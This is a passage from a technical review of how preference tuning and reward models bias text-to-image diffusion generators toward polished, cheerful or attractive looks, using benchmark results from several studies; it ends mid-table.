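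| Test | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DDPO, aesthetic | DDPO, alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Li and colleagues** | | | |
| Animation, HPSv2.1 | 25.9 | 18.2 | 20.5 |
| Concept art, HPSv2.1 | 24.7 | 19.0 | 20.5 |
| Painting, HPSv2.1 | 24.7 | 19.2 | 20.1 |
| Photo, HPSv2.1 | 25.6 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| Parti-Prompts, HPSv2.1 | 25.7 | 20.7 | 19.0 |
| Parti-Prompts, aesthetic score | 5.23 | 4.99 | 4.93 |
| Parti-Prompts, PickScore | 18.4 | 19.2 | 19.3 |
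| ***TextCraftor*** | | | |
| Parti-Prompts, HPSv2 | 0.270 | 0.264 | 0.268 |
| Parti-Prompts, aesthetic score | 5.26 | 5.14 | 5.26 |
| Parti-Prompts, PickScore | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.7 |

In both papers, the generator tuned for aesthetic score has a lower aesthetic score than the base model on Parti-Prompts. The fall from 25.9 to 18.2 on animation prompts could therefore reflect more than HPSv2.1 giving low scores to the look that the aesthetics predictor rewards. Neither a global shift toward artwork nor a learned preference for pictures the predictor scores highly explains the lower aesthetic score, since either should have raised it on any prompt. The benefit that Black and colleagues saw for new animals and, less strongly, for objects seems to have disappeared on longer and more varied prompts. *TextCraftor* attributes this to the narrow set of training prompts, and also describes DDPO as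 suffering from forgetting, the loss of abilities that the base model had.

The two papers differ on how large the damage is. Li and colleagues find a drop of about a fifth in HPSv2.1 on Parti-Prompts for the aesthetic generator, while *TextCraftor* finds a drop of about 2% in the older HPSv2, whose scale may differ. Their results also differ on whether PickScore rises. Both papers sample with a guidance strength of 7.5, whereas Black and colleagues tuned at 5, and this mismatch may have made the results worse.

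In *TextCraftor*, annotators compared its images with those of other generators on Parti-Prompts, judging both quality and fit to the prompt. They preferred *TextCraftor* to plain Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 71.7% of comparisons, to the DDPO aesthetic generator in 66.2%, and to the alignment generator in 56.7%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these figures imply that people would choose the aesthetic generator over the base model about 56% of the time, and the alignment generator about 66% of the time. These estimates are indirect, but they are hard to reconcile with severe damage. The tables are therefore good evidence that a reward learned on 45 animals may not carry over to varied prompts, but weaker evidence that people would dislike the results.

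### Tuning on more prompts

The main experiment in *PRDP* uses more than 100,000 training prompts from HPDv2. The method compares pairs of images for the same prompt and trains the generator toward the optimum derived earlier. With HPSv2 as the reward, the score on 500 of the training prompts rose from 0.269 to 0.318. The gains on new prompts were similar:

| Test prompts | Base model | After tuning | Gain |
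|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2, seen in training | 0.269 | 0.318 | +0.049 |
| Pick-a-Pic, new | 0.267 | 0.305 | +0.039 |
| Animation, new | 0.274 | 0.322 | +0.049 |
| Concept art, new | 0.266 | 0.318 | +0.052 |
| Painting, new | 0.265 | 0.317 | +0.052 |
| Photo, new | 0.275 | 0.316 | +0.041 |

The generator did not just memorise what to do for each training prompt, but this would be true whether it had learned a global style shift or prompt-conditional preferences. Photos gained less than the other three HPDv2 categories, as they did with DRaFT.

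More prompts did not help DDPO. In the same large experiment, it produced irrelevant images or noise and scored below the base model in every HPSv2 test. *PRDP* attributes this to how DDPO standardises rewards. With 45 prompts, each one recurs often enough for DDPO to estimate its average reward, but with 100,000, each appears only about five times. DDPO then uses an average over all prompts, so an image's standardised reward depends partly on how easy its prompt is. The 45-prompt run also became unstable when the researchers removed the per-prompt average.

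These results don't isolate the effect of the number of prompts. *PRDP* tests its 45-prompt generators only on the prompts used to tune them, and the failures in the *ReNeg* table come from a different method and reward. *TextCraftor* draws its training prompts from a set of more than 10 million and improves on the base model across Parti-Prompts, but it also combines several rewards and tunes a different part of the system. Its images still tend to be more artistic, sharp and colourful, which the paper attributes to the reward models. Evidently, a broad training set can prevent the losses seen with DDPO, but the images can still share a look.

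Recent work has chosen training prompts more carefully, mainly to save computation. Hu and colleagues use their SPROUT method to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts from GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether an image contains what its prompt describes. After each training step, a small text model predicts which prompts would produce the largest updates. SPROUT favours those prompts but chooses among them at random to keep the batch varied.

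SPROUT needed 2.3 times fewer training steps than uniform sampling to reach the same best score on new GenEval prompts. The advantage also held on two other benchmarks and under four reward models not used in training. The choice of training prompts therefore affects how fast performance on new prompts improves. But the scores do not show whether the chosen prompts taught the model prompt-specific preferences or pushed it harder toward a shared style.

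One could isolate the effect of the number of prompts by tuning the same generator with the same method and reward on 45, 1,000 and 100,000 prompts, generating the same total number of images each time. If the change in look on new prompts is about the same in all three runs, a global style shift is likely. If the change varies more across kinds of prompt as the training set grows, the generator is probably learning preferences specific to those kinds.

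### Why a higher score is not enough

A global shift and a conditional preference can get the same average score, even when the reward model correctly distinguishes the two. In the earlier example of the glossy dogs and the pencil sketches, a test set might contain nine prompts like "a dog" for every sketch prompt. An image gains one point for gloss on an ordinary prompt and loses one for gloss on a sketch prompt.

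The conditional preference raises gloss from 50% to 90% on ordinary prompts and lowers it from 5% to 0.6% on sketches, so the average score rises by $0.9 \times 0.40 + 0.1 \times 0.044 \approx 0.36$. The 99-fold global shift raises gloss to 99% on ordinary prompts and 84% on sketches, and the average rises by $0.9 \times 0.49 - 0.1 \times 0.79 \approx 0.36$. The two generators get about the same score, although the global shift adds unwanted gloss to most sketches. If the reward model favours gloss on every prompt, the global shift will score higher.

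Testing on new prompts rules out memorisation, but neither a global style shift nor prompt-conditional preference learning requires memorisation. The test does not distinguish between the two, because people usually want similar things from images for the new prompts and the training prompts. Reporting scores by category helps a little, but "painting" and "photo" are broad categories, and a reward model can have its own bias within each.

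The missing measurement is a comparison of each prompt's log-odds shift with people's preferences for that prompt. For the animal experiments, researchers could generate perhaps 200 images per new prompt before and after tuning, and have people or a classifier label each image as a drawing or a photograph. The new prompts should include some for which most people want a photograph, such as a toaster for a shop's catalogue.

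It also helps to compare the tuned generator with the base model when the same style phrase is added to every prompt, which shifts the style globally without tuning. Clark and colleagues used such a baseline in their aesthetic experiment, where the best phrase they found asked for a "stunning beautiful oil painting" of the animal in cinematic, golden light. If the tuned generator scores no higher on new prompts than the base model with its best fixed phrase, its score is not evidence that it learned more than a global style.

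*TextCraftor* reports that automatically adding descriptive words to Parti-Prompts raised the base model's aesthetic score from 5.26 to 5.71, while tuning the text encoder on that reward raised it only to 5.52. The added words also lowered PickScore and HPSv2, probably because the images matched the original prompts less well. The words varied from prompt to prompt, so this was not a pure test of a fixed style, but it shows that the aesthetic score can rise this much without changing the model's weights.

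## Prompts that ask for the opposite style

In 2023, Clark and colleagues noticed that one of their tuned generators sometimes added detail when the prompt called for a simpler style, which they call overgeneralising the reward. Their appendix shows detailed pictures it made from prompts for simple drawings. They had trained the generator on the HPDv2 prompts with a weighted sum of three rewards (PickScore, HPSv2 and the LAION aesthetic score), and its images were generally more detailed and stylised than the base model's.

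The same generator had become better at following some other prompts. For "a raccoon washing dishes", it almost always produced a faithful picture, while the base model did so less than half the time. Clark and colleagues attribute this to PickScore and HPSv2, which both compare the image with the prompt. Tuning thus seems to have made the generator better at depicting the requested content but worse at following a request for simplicity. The examples show that this problem exists, but the paper doesn't report how often the simple drawings failed.

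### Three hundred requests for flawed pictures

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, measured this failure in ten generators. They argue that people have good reasons to ask for blur, clashing colours or ugliness, for instance in satire or experimental art, and that generators should follow such prompts.

Guo and colleagues took 300 captions at random from COCO. For each one, they picked two to four of twelve image qualities at random and had Qwen3-VL-235B, a large model that handles both text and images, rewrite the caption to request bad versions of them. The qualities came from VisionReward, a dataset in which people rated images separately on features such as clarity, lighting, colour and emotion. Its guidelines describe what a bad rating means for each quality. Each generator then made one image from the original caption and one from the rewritten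 prompt.

The same Qwen model judged which of the two images better matched the rewritten prompt. A generator succeeded if the judge chose the image made from that prompt, even if the difference was small. A tie counted as a failure. As a check, 18 people labelled a total of 40 cases, and the judge agreed with their labels 85% of the time under this rule. Using one model to both write the prompts and judge the results is a weakness, but it applies to every generator, so it should affect comparisons between generators less than it affects the absolute success rates.

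Guo and colleagues also scored both images with HPSv3, always against the original caption, so a high score for the second image suggests that it looks conventionally good and lacks the flaws requested in the rewritten prompt. Both columns below are derived from the second image's score and its difference from the first, which the paper reports.

| Generator | Tuned for | Success rate | HPSv3, original caption | HPSv3, rewritten prompt |
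|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | (base model) | 56% | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux | HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 36% | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| PrefFlux | Complex prompts | 60% | 13.0 | 10.2 |
| Flux Krea | One team's taste | 78% | 12.1 | 7.7 |
| SDXL | (base model) | 72% | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Playground 2.5 | Aesthetics | 58% | 11.3 | 7.1 |
| SD3.5M | (base model) | 71% | 11.7 | 6.5 |
| SD3.5M-GenEval | Correct objects | 72% | 11.5 | 6.6 |
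| SD3.5M-PickScore | PickScore | 69% | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| Nano Banana | Unknown | 99% | 12.1 | 2.7 |

DanceFlux is Flux Dev further tuned with DanceGRPO. About 64% of the time, its image for the rewritten prompt matched that prompt no better than its ordinary image did, compared with 44% for Flux Dev. Playground, which Guo and colleagues treat as an aesthetics-tuned variant of SDXL, also succeeded less often than SDXL. Both differences are statistically significant (p < 0.00001).

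Tuning SD3.5M, the medium version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, on PickScore lowered its success rate by two percentage points, which is well within chance (p = 0.57). This does not count against a global style shift, because the success rate compares two images from the same generator, and after a uniform shift the second image would still be the less glossy of the two. The success rate measures whether the request still changes the image, so the scores are needed to tell whether the image has moved toward the preferred look.

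### Comparing the rise in score

The next table gives the rise in HPSv3 from each base model to its aesthetics-tuned counterpart.

| Comparison | Rise, original captions | Rise, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DanceFlux over Flux Dev | +1.7 | +3.7 |
| SD3.5M-PickScore over SD3.5M | +1.7 | +4.1 |
| Playground over SDXL | +2.8 | +2.7 |

If the preference were prompt-conditional, the second column would show little or no rise. Instead, all three rose nearly as much as on the original captions, or more. DanceFlux's pictures for the rewritten prompts, which asked for flaws, scored higher on average for conventional attractiveness than the pictures its base model, Flux Dev, made from the original captions (12.8 against 12.2).

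In two of the comparisons, scores rise more than twice as much on the rewritten prompts. A uniform shift can produce this difference if scores have a ceiling, so it does not necessarily mean that tuning affected those prompts more strongly. Images for the original captions already score near the top and have little room to improve, while flawed images start lower.

Two of the three pairs fit this explanation well. Guo and colleagues say that typical images of high aesthetic quality score around 15. If 15 is the ceiling, Flux Dev starts 2.8 points below it on the original captions and 5.9 below on the rewritten prompts. DanceFlux closes 60% of the first gap and 63% of the second. SD3.5M-PickScore closes 53% and 49%. Playground does not fit, since it closes 43% and 26%. However, SDXL scores so far below 15 on both kinds of prompt that the ceiling may have had little effect on this pair. A uniform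 shift would then produce roughly equal rises, and the rises were roughly equal. Three comparisons are too few to settle how the ceiling works, and 15 is only a rough figure.

There is also a reason to expect unequal rises without a ceiling. Suppose tuning follows the optimum derived earlier and the reward $g$ ignores the prompt. For a small shift, the average of any score $s$ on prompt $c$ then changes by approximately

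$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{tuned}}[s \mid c] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[s \mid c] \approx \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(s, g \mid c)}{\beta}$$

The covariance is large when the base model's images for that prompt vary widely in both $s$ and $g$, and small when they are all alike. Flux Dev met the request for flaws in only 56% of cases, so its images for a rewritten prompt may include both flawed and polished ones. Tuning can then raise the average by making the polished ones more common. Images for an ordinary caption may all be polished already, so tuning has less room to raise their average this way. Publishing how much scores vary within each prompt would make this explanation testable.

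HPSv3 is only a proxy for the log-odds shift because it does not measure how likely the generator is to produce a given look. The score also combines many visual qualities with the fit to the original caption. If a rewritten prompt asks for a cluttered scene or an unclear main object, an image that complies may lose points for content as well as style.

The rises are more even on a second measure in the same paper. Guo and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on VisionReward's ratings to score the individual qualities of an image without seeing the prompt. If the two published figures for this judge cover the same qualities, DanceFlux's score rises by 1.1 on the original captions and 1.5 on the rewritten prompts, SD3.5M-PickScore's by 0.6 and 0.8, and Playground's by 0.7 and 0.6. Much of the imbalance in the HPSv3 scores may therefore come from HPSv3's scale. But on both measures, tuning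 moved the images toward the preferred look even when the prompt asked for the opposite.

### Angry, fearful and sad faces

Preference tuning can push traits other than quality in one direction. Guo and colleagues also tested emotion, using 30 templates with four emotions each. Each prompt mentioned the emotion once and was otherwise neutral. They used BLIP, an image-text matching model without preference tuning, to score how well the face showed the emotion.

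| Generator | Angry | Fearful | Sad | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| DanceFlux | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| PrefFlux | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Flux Krea | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Nano Banana | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

DanceFlux scored lower than Flux Dev on all three negative emotions and higher on happiness. When asked for an angry or sad face, it usually produced a neutral or even a cheerful one. This is what one would expect if tuning had made every face more cheerful, raising scores for happiness and lowering them for other emotions.

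A general loss of response to emotion words explains this result less well, because it should have lowered the score for happiness too. However, the happiness score rose by only 0.11, and with only 30 templates that rise may partly be noise. The anger score fell by more than twice as much. BLIP's scores do not measure the share of images that show the emotion, so they cannot be converted directly into log-odds shifts.

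PrefFlux also starts from Flux Dev, but it was tuned mainly to follow complex prompts. It scored about the same as Flux Dev on anger and sadness and higher on fear. Tuning therefore does not by itself make faces more cheerful, and something in the reward used for DanceFlux probably favours cheerful faces. Guo and colleagues also tested separately whether reward models prefer positive emotions.

The shift also affected the mood of whole scenes. For a prompt about the horror of war, DanceFlux made a clean picture with a warm, happy feeling. Flux Krea, Playground and Nano Banana kept the critical content, and Flux Dev fell in between. Guo and colleagues do not score social criticism because they consider any such score too subjective, so these pictures only illustrate the shift.

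### Starting from a flawed picture

DanceFlux might fail because it rarely produces a flawed image to refine. To test this, Guo and colleagues gave it images in which Nano Banana had produced the requested flaws. DanceFlux reworked them using the same prompt that had asked for the flaws, at a setting that retains part of the starting image. Flux Krea reworked the same images for comparison.

Both generators made the pictures more conventional, but DanceFlux had the larger effect. Its versions scored 3.1 points higher on HPSv3 than the starting images, compared with 2.2 for Flux Krea. On the smaller Qwen judge, scores rose by 1.07 for DanceFlux and 0.64 for Flux Krea. Some rise was likely for any generator, because the starting images had been chosen for their low scores and new versions would tend to be less extreme.

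DanceFlux therefore moves images toward its preferred look even when both the prompt and the starting picture point the other way. The test doesn't show how much of this comes from the DanceGRPO tuning, because Flux Krea comes from a rawer version of Flux and was tuned differently. Guo and colleagues did not include Flux Dev, the obvious comparison, in this test.

### Generators that complied

Several generators in the study responded well to requests for flaws. Nano Banana, a closed model from Google, succeeded 99% of the time. Its HPSv3 score fell from 12.1 on the original captions to 2.7 on the rewritten prompts, by far the largest drop of any generator. On the original captions it scored about the same as Flux Dev, so a generator can make conventionally attractive pictures by default and still make ugly ones on request. This is consistent with a prompt-conditional preference. But Google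 has not published a pre-tuning version to compare against, so the result does not show whether Nano Banana learned this from preference tuning or kept an ability it already had.

Flux Krea was the most successful of the Flux models, at 78%. Its developers tuned it to their own team's taste to avoid a typical AI look. Guo and colleagues suggest it did well because it started from a version without earlier aesthetic tuning and had only light tuning afterwards, or because it was not tuned to preferences averaged over many people. They cannot separate these explanations without testing the raw version.

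Flux Krea's result also suggests that Flux Dev is not a neutral starting point. Guo and colleagues think Flux Dev has probably had aesthetic tuning already, which may be why it succeeded only 56% of the time. If so, comparing DanceFlux with Flux Dev measures only the latest part of the shift.

The version of SD3.5M tuned on GenEval serves as a control. It was trained with Flow-GRPO, like the PickScore version, but was rewarded for images that contained the right objects. Its scores were only 0.2 lower than the base model's on the original captions and almost identical on the rewritten prompts. Reinforcement learning therefore does not in itself push images toward a polished look, though the PickScore version shows that it does when the reward favours that look.

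### DivGenBench and preference mode collapse

A generator with a strong global style shift should also produce less variety across prompts that ask for different looks. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivGenBench, a benchmark to test this. The paper uses the term "preference mode collapse" for cases where tuning makes a generator converge on a narrow set of high-scoring images.

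The benchmark has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four kinds of request:

- **Identity.** Portraits of people who differ in age, ethnicity, gender and features such as arched eyebrows.
- **Style.** Scenes in one of 27 historical art styles, such as Rococo or Ukiyo-e.
- **Layout.** Two to five copies of a common object.
- **Tone.** Scenes with one of 18 descriptions of saturation, contrast or brightness, including muted and dimly lit pictures as well as neon colours.

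Chen and colleagues measure each kind differently. For identity, they use a face-recognition network to turn each face into a vector, then average the similarity between all pairs of faces. For style, they match each generated picture to the most similar painting in a large collection. They then estimate what share of the collection would be matched with unlimited pictures, and divide this by the share for a separate set of real paintings. For layout, they compare the positions of objects in images made from the same prompt. For tone, they add the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast across images.

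They tuned Flux Dev with HPSv2.1 as the only reward, for 300 steps each with DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. (They also propose a remedy and report runs that add CLIP as a second reward.)

| Measure | Flux Dev | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 score | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.367 |
| Similarity between faces | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 |
| Style coverage | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 |
| Layout variety | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 |
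| Spread of tones | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.522 | 0.517 |

As the reward rose, variety fell on every measure. Style coverage fell by about a quarter with DanceGRPO and three quarters with Flow-GRPO. The example images show nearly identical faces for prompts that described different people, and the same general look for prompts that asked for dark or black-and-white pictures.

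Layout variety is measured among images for a single prompt. Strong tuning on a prompt-conditional preference would also make those images more alike, so the fall in layout variety is not evidence for a global style shift. The other three measures compare images across prompts. A generator that had learned what people want from each prompt should keep Rococo pictures different from Ukiyo-e ones, even if all its Rococo pictures looked the same.

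If tuning raised the saturation of every image by the same amount, the images would be more colourful, but the standard deviation of their saturation would not change. A uniform shift reduces the spread only when it pushes many images near the limit. In the earlier example, the difference in gloss between ordinary dogs and pencil sketches is 45 percentage points in the base model, 58 after the ninefold shift, and 15 after the 99-fold shift. The narrower range of tones is therefore consistent with either a very strong global shift or a generator that responds less to words about tone.

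None of these measures tests whether an image has the style or tone its prompt requested. A generator that produced neon colours when asked for muted ones, and muted colours when asked for neon, would get the same tone score as one that got both right. In a study that partly addresses this, 20 people saw sets of images from five generators and chose the set that best reflected the requested variety without repeating itself. Random choices would give each generator 20%. For tone, people chose Flux Dev 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. For style, they chose Flux Dev 18.2% of the time and Flow-GRPO 8.6%.

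The losses depended on the tuning method as well as the reward. Chen and colleagues also tuned with a third method, SRPO, for its recommended 20 steps, using HPSv2.1 as the reward. Style coverage rose to 0.234, faces became slightly more varied, and the spread of tones fell only to 0.352. But the HPSv2.1 score fell from 0.310 to 0.296. This result therefore does not show that a generator can raise its HPSv2.1 score a lot without losing variety.

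### Does tuning damage prompt-following in general?

A tuned generator might also fail on opposite-style prompts because it has become worse at following prompts of any kind. If the words "blurry" and "dull" had less effect on its output, it would produce images in its usual style, and the result would resemble a global style shift.

Chen and colleagues provide good evidence that such damage can occur. After tuning on HPSv2.1 alone, the GenEval score fell from 0.663 to about 0.52 with both DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. GenEval tests what an image contains, so a preference for glossy pictures should have little effect on the score. The CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, also fell, from 0.315 to 0.293 with DanceGRPO and 0.283 with Flow-GRPO. Some tuned generators drew the wrong number of sandwiches or bears, and failed to draw well-known characters named in the prompt,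 such as Iron Man.

Hong and colleagues saw a similar conflict in Janus-Pro, a different kind of image generator. When they tuned it with HPS as the only reward, its aesthetic score rose, but its images had more composition errors according to an object detector and matched the prompt less well according to another model. On the WISE benchmark, however, its prompt-consistency score rose from 0.242 to 0.296 after the same tuning, so whether prompt-following gets worse depends on the kind of instruction tested.

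General damage cannot explain all of the results from Guo and colleagues. If DanceFlux had only stopped responding to requests for flaws, its images for the rewritten prompts should look like Flux Dev's ordinary images and score at most about 12.2, but they scored 12.8. DanceFlux also scored higher than Flux Dev on the original captions, which do not ask for flaws. A shift toward the preferred look must account for at least part of the change.

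SD3.5M-PickScore separates the two explanations more clearly. Tuning raised its HPSv3 score on the rewritten prompts by 4.1 points while its success rate barely changed. Its BLIP score for matching those prompts stayed about the same as well (0.942, against 0.938 for the base model). The generator still responded to the request, but from a more polished starting point. DanceFlux's BLIP score fell from 0.893 to 0.813, so in its case some loss of prompt-following probably added to the shift. (That fall is hard to interpret on its own, since an image that lacks the requested flaws also matches the rewritten prompt less well.)

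The other evidence against general damage is that tuning improved results for requests that suit the preferred look. DanceFlux got better at happy faces but worse at angry ones, and the generator from Clark and colleagues drew the raccoon washing dishes more reliably but added detail to simple drawings. If tuning had only weakened the effect of the prompt, results should have worsened for both kinds of request.

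The results suggest that all the aesthetics-tuned generators Guo and colleagues tested show a global style shift, and that heavy tuning on HPSv2.1 also weakens prompt-following itself. It is unclear how much each effect contributes to the collapse on DivGenBench, because the benchmark's combined measures do not show which way the images moved.

This could be tested using the benchmark's existing images for tone prompts. Suppose the base model's average saturation is 0.7 for neon prompts and 0.3 for muted ones. If tuning mainly weakened the effect of the prompt, the two averages would move toward each other, to perhaps 0.55 and 0.45. If tuning caused a global shift toward strong colour, both would rise, for example to 0.82 and 0.45 if the shift were equal in log-odds. The muted average is 0.45 in both cases, and only the neon average differs. A test of opposite-style prompts should therefore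 also include prompts that ask for more of the preferred look.

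## Whether the reward models themselves prefer one look

Preference tuning can teach a generator only what the reward model scores. If the reward model scores glossy images higher almost regardless of the style a prompt asks for, a generator that makes every image glossier has learned its target correctly, and the fault lies in the reward. Nearly all of the style preference would then be in $g$, the part of the reward that is the same for every prompt, and very little in $h$, the part that varies with the prompt. Researchers can check this without tuning a generator by comparing the scores reward models give to different images and prompts.

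### Picking the image that fits the prompt

Guo and colleagues used their requests for flawed pictures to test reward models as well as generators. Each reward model scored the ordinary and the flawed image in each pair against the rewritten prompt. It was correct if it gave the higher score to the image the Qwen judge had chosen. They dropped the ties, and on the remaining pairs Qwen agreed with their human raters 92% of the time.

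The table also includes HPS, the predecessor of HPSv2, and MPS, a reward model that learned from ratings of several aspects of an image. The second column, based on *HPSv3*, shows whether the choices used for training came from people using an image generator or from recruited annotators.

| Model | Source of choices | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | (no preference training) | 0.965 | 0.888 |
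| CLIP | (no preference training) | 0.913 | 0.810 |
| PickScore | Users | 0.851 | 0.713 |
| HPS | Users | 0.835 | 0.650 |
| ImageReward | Annotators | 0.762 | 0.709 |
| MPS | Annotators | 0.706 | 0.580 |
| HPSv2.1 | Annotators | 0.565 | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | Mostly annotators | 0.381 | 0.385 |

HPSv3 gave the wrong image the higher score in 62% of pairs. Guessing would be wrong in 50%, so random error does not explain the result. The model tended to score the cleaner image higher even when the prompt specified the other one.

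The results for CLIP and BLIP rule out the simplest explanation for the reward models' poor results, that the rewritten prompts were too complicated for models of this size. Both are fairly small models trained only to match images with text. The reward models PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS build on CLIP, and ImageReward builds on BLIP. All four did worse than the model they started from, which suggests that training on human choices weakened an ability the original model already had. The same comparison isn't available for HPSv3, because Guo and colleagues did not test the vision-language model it builds on.

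Accuracy overstates how well some of these models judge the images. CLIP's accuracy and F1 score (another measure in the study) imply that the flawed image was the right answer in about nine tenths of the pairs, so a model that always scored flawed images higher would have been right about that often. The last column, the area under the ROC curve, corrects for this by measuring whether a model favours the flawed image more strongly when that image is the right answer. A value of 0.5 is chance. The values in this column depend on the few pairs in which the clean image was right, but they rank the models in almost the same order as accuracy does.

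PickScore did about as well as GPT-5-Chat, a much larger general model that agreed with Qwen on 85% of pairs. But a reward model can pass this test and still have a strong preference that it applies to every prompt. Suppose it gives a polished image two extra points on every prompt, and gives an image three points for having the blur that the prompt requested. The blurred image correctly wins by one point. During tuning, however, the generator makes several images for that prompt. If all of them are about equally blurred, they all get the same three points, and the one that is most polished in other respects scores highest. Training would then reinforce polish even on a prompt where the reward model chooses correctly.

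One can separate the two parts by scoring both images against both prompts. Let $x_f$ be the flawed image and $x_o$ the ordinary one, and let $c_f$ and $c_o$ be their prompts. In the difference

$$\big[r(x_f,c_f)-r(x_o,c_f)\big]-\big[r(x_f,c_o)-r(x_o,c_o)\big]$$

the shared part $g$ cancels and only $h$ is left. A large positive value for HPSv3 would mean that it responds to the request but not by enough to outweigh its preference for polish. A value near zero would mean that it ignores the request. Guo and colleagues computed all four scores, so their data could settle which is true.

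### Emotions, photographs and paintings

The emotion test used more closely matched images. Guo and colleagues used Nano Banana to generate a happy picture and then edit it into angry, fearful and sad versions, keeping everything else the same. Each reward model scored the happy picture and one of the others against a prompt that described the negative emotion.

| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
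|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| HPSv2 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| ImageReward | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| HPSv3 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

When the prompt described anger, HPSv3 scored the happy picture higher 81% of the time. Part of this could come from the study's design, because the happy picture was always the original, and editing may have left small defects in the others that lowered their scores. Such defects are unlikely to explain an error rate of 81%, but they could matter for error rates closer to 50%.

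Guo and colleagues also tested HPSv3 on 2,928 real photographs that break the usual rules of attractive photography. On average, it scored the photograph, which fit the description, 5.90 points lower than a clean image that did not. For scale, the standard deviation of its scores for Nano Banana's ordinary pictures is about 3 points. Because the photographs are real, a generator's clumsy attempts at blur or bad lighting cannot explain the result. *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the study, also reports that professional photographs of this kind rank below the output of many generators on HPSv3.

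A further test used about 10,000 paintings from the LAPIS dataset. Qwen wrote a factual caption for each painting, and the reward models scored the painting against it. The paintings scored well below AI-generated images, and some reward models ranked them below images from early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4. To check the captions, Guo and colleagues shuffled them among the paintings. BLIP's matching score fell from 0.996 to 0.086, so the original captions did describe their paintings, and bad captions cannot explain the low rewards.

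The paintings are weaker evidence than the photographs. Tuning compares only images made for the same prompt, so the generator learns nothing from a low score shared by every image for an abstract-painting prompt. Comparing a painting with an AI-generated picture for a different prompt doesn't show whether the painting would score lower than a glossier version of itself. Most reward models also learned only from generated images, so real paintings are unfamiliar inputs. Guo and colleagues reply that tuning on these scores would still discourage a generator from producing such styles, but that follows only if images in those styles also score lower than other images for the same prompt.

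### Attractive faces

All these tests change many features of an image at once. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tried to change one at a time. They took 100 photographs from CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits labelled for 40 attributes such as "young", "chubby" and "attractive". They used an editing network to strengthen or weaken each attribute in each photograph by four random amounts, producing 16,000 faces. The reward models scored every face with the caption "a photo of a face", and Mannering and colleagues measured how closely the score followed the strength of the edit.

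For four of the five reward models, attractiveness had the strongest correlation of all 40 attributes: 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. For ImageReward it was 0.30, and three other attributes ranked higher. Attractiveness was not among the top five attributes for CLIP or the LAION aesthetics predictor. As in the choice test, the preference seems to have come from training on people's choices, not from CLIP.

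Mannering and colleagues repeated the test with an empty caption, a caption that named the edited attribute, and a detailed caption written by a language model. The correlation with attractiveness persisted with the empty caption. Without a prompt, the score cannot depend on a requested style, so this result is close to a direct measurement of $g$ for one feature. It is not exact, because $g$ is an average over real prompts and an empty caption is an unusual input. The detailed captions, which described the face, usually reduced the correlation and removed it for ImageReward, so the preference is largely but not entirely independent of the prompt in most of these models.

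The editing network may have changed more than intended. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that a more "attractive" face might also have smoother skin or fewer defects, so they tested HPSv3, the only one of these reward models trained on many real photographs, on unedited faces. Its scores correlated with human labels of attractiveness at 0.35 in each of two datasets. This is well below 0.52 and corresponds to about 12% of the variation in scores. Attractiveness was still the best predictor of the score among the CelebA-HQ attributes.

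In another experiment, Mannering and colleagues generated 5,000 images with each of three generators from the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". They then applied ReNO, which adjusts each image's starting noise to raise its reward and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. A separate network, trained on human labels, rated attractiveness from 0 to 1. With HPSv2.1 as the reward, the average rating rose from 0.15 to 0.87 for PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo.

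The push toward attractive faces in this result must come from the reward, because ReNO optimises each image under its own prompt without training the generator, so nothing can carry over from other prompts. Part of the push may still be an error in encoding the prompt, since a text encoder could place "unattractive" close to "attractive". Running the same test with plain CLIP as the reward would show how much of the effect this error explains.

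Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, applied the same method to pictures of people, using prompts that did not mention race or gender. After images of Black people were optimised for HPS or ImageReward, a classifier labelled more than 80% of them as white. The direction of such shifts depends on the reward model. Optimising for ImageReward changed the label from female to male on 39% of the images labelled female, while in tests by Mannering and colleagues, HPSv2.1 changed 61 faces from male to female and 3 from female to male. Each reward model seems to favour its own look, so generators tuned on different reward models need not converge on the same one.

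Some of these biases depend on the prompt. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that when the prompt names an occupation, the scores follow the share of women in that job in the United States. A generator that learned this would change its pictures of nurses and engineers in different directions. That would count as a prompt-conditional preference, though not one that many users would want. Showing that tuning depends on the prompt therefore does not show that it has learned what people want from each prompt.

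### Where the preference comes from

Reward models learn from annotators' choices, many of which can be predicted without reading the prompt. For four datasets, *HPSv3* reports how often those choices match the preferences of the LAION aesthetics predictor, which scores only the image, and of CLIP, which compares the image with the prompt.

| Test set | Source of choices | Aesthetics predictor | CLIP |
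|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv3 | Annotators | 59.9% | 48.6% |
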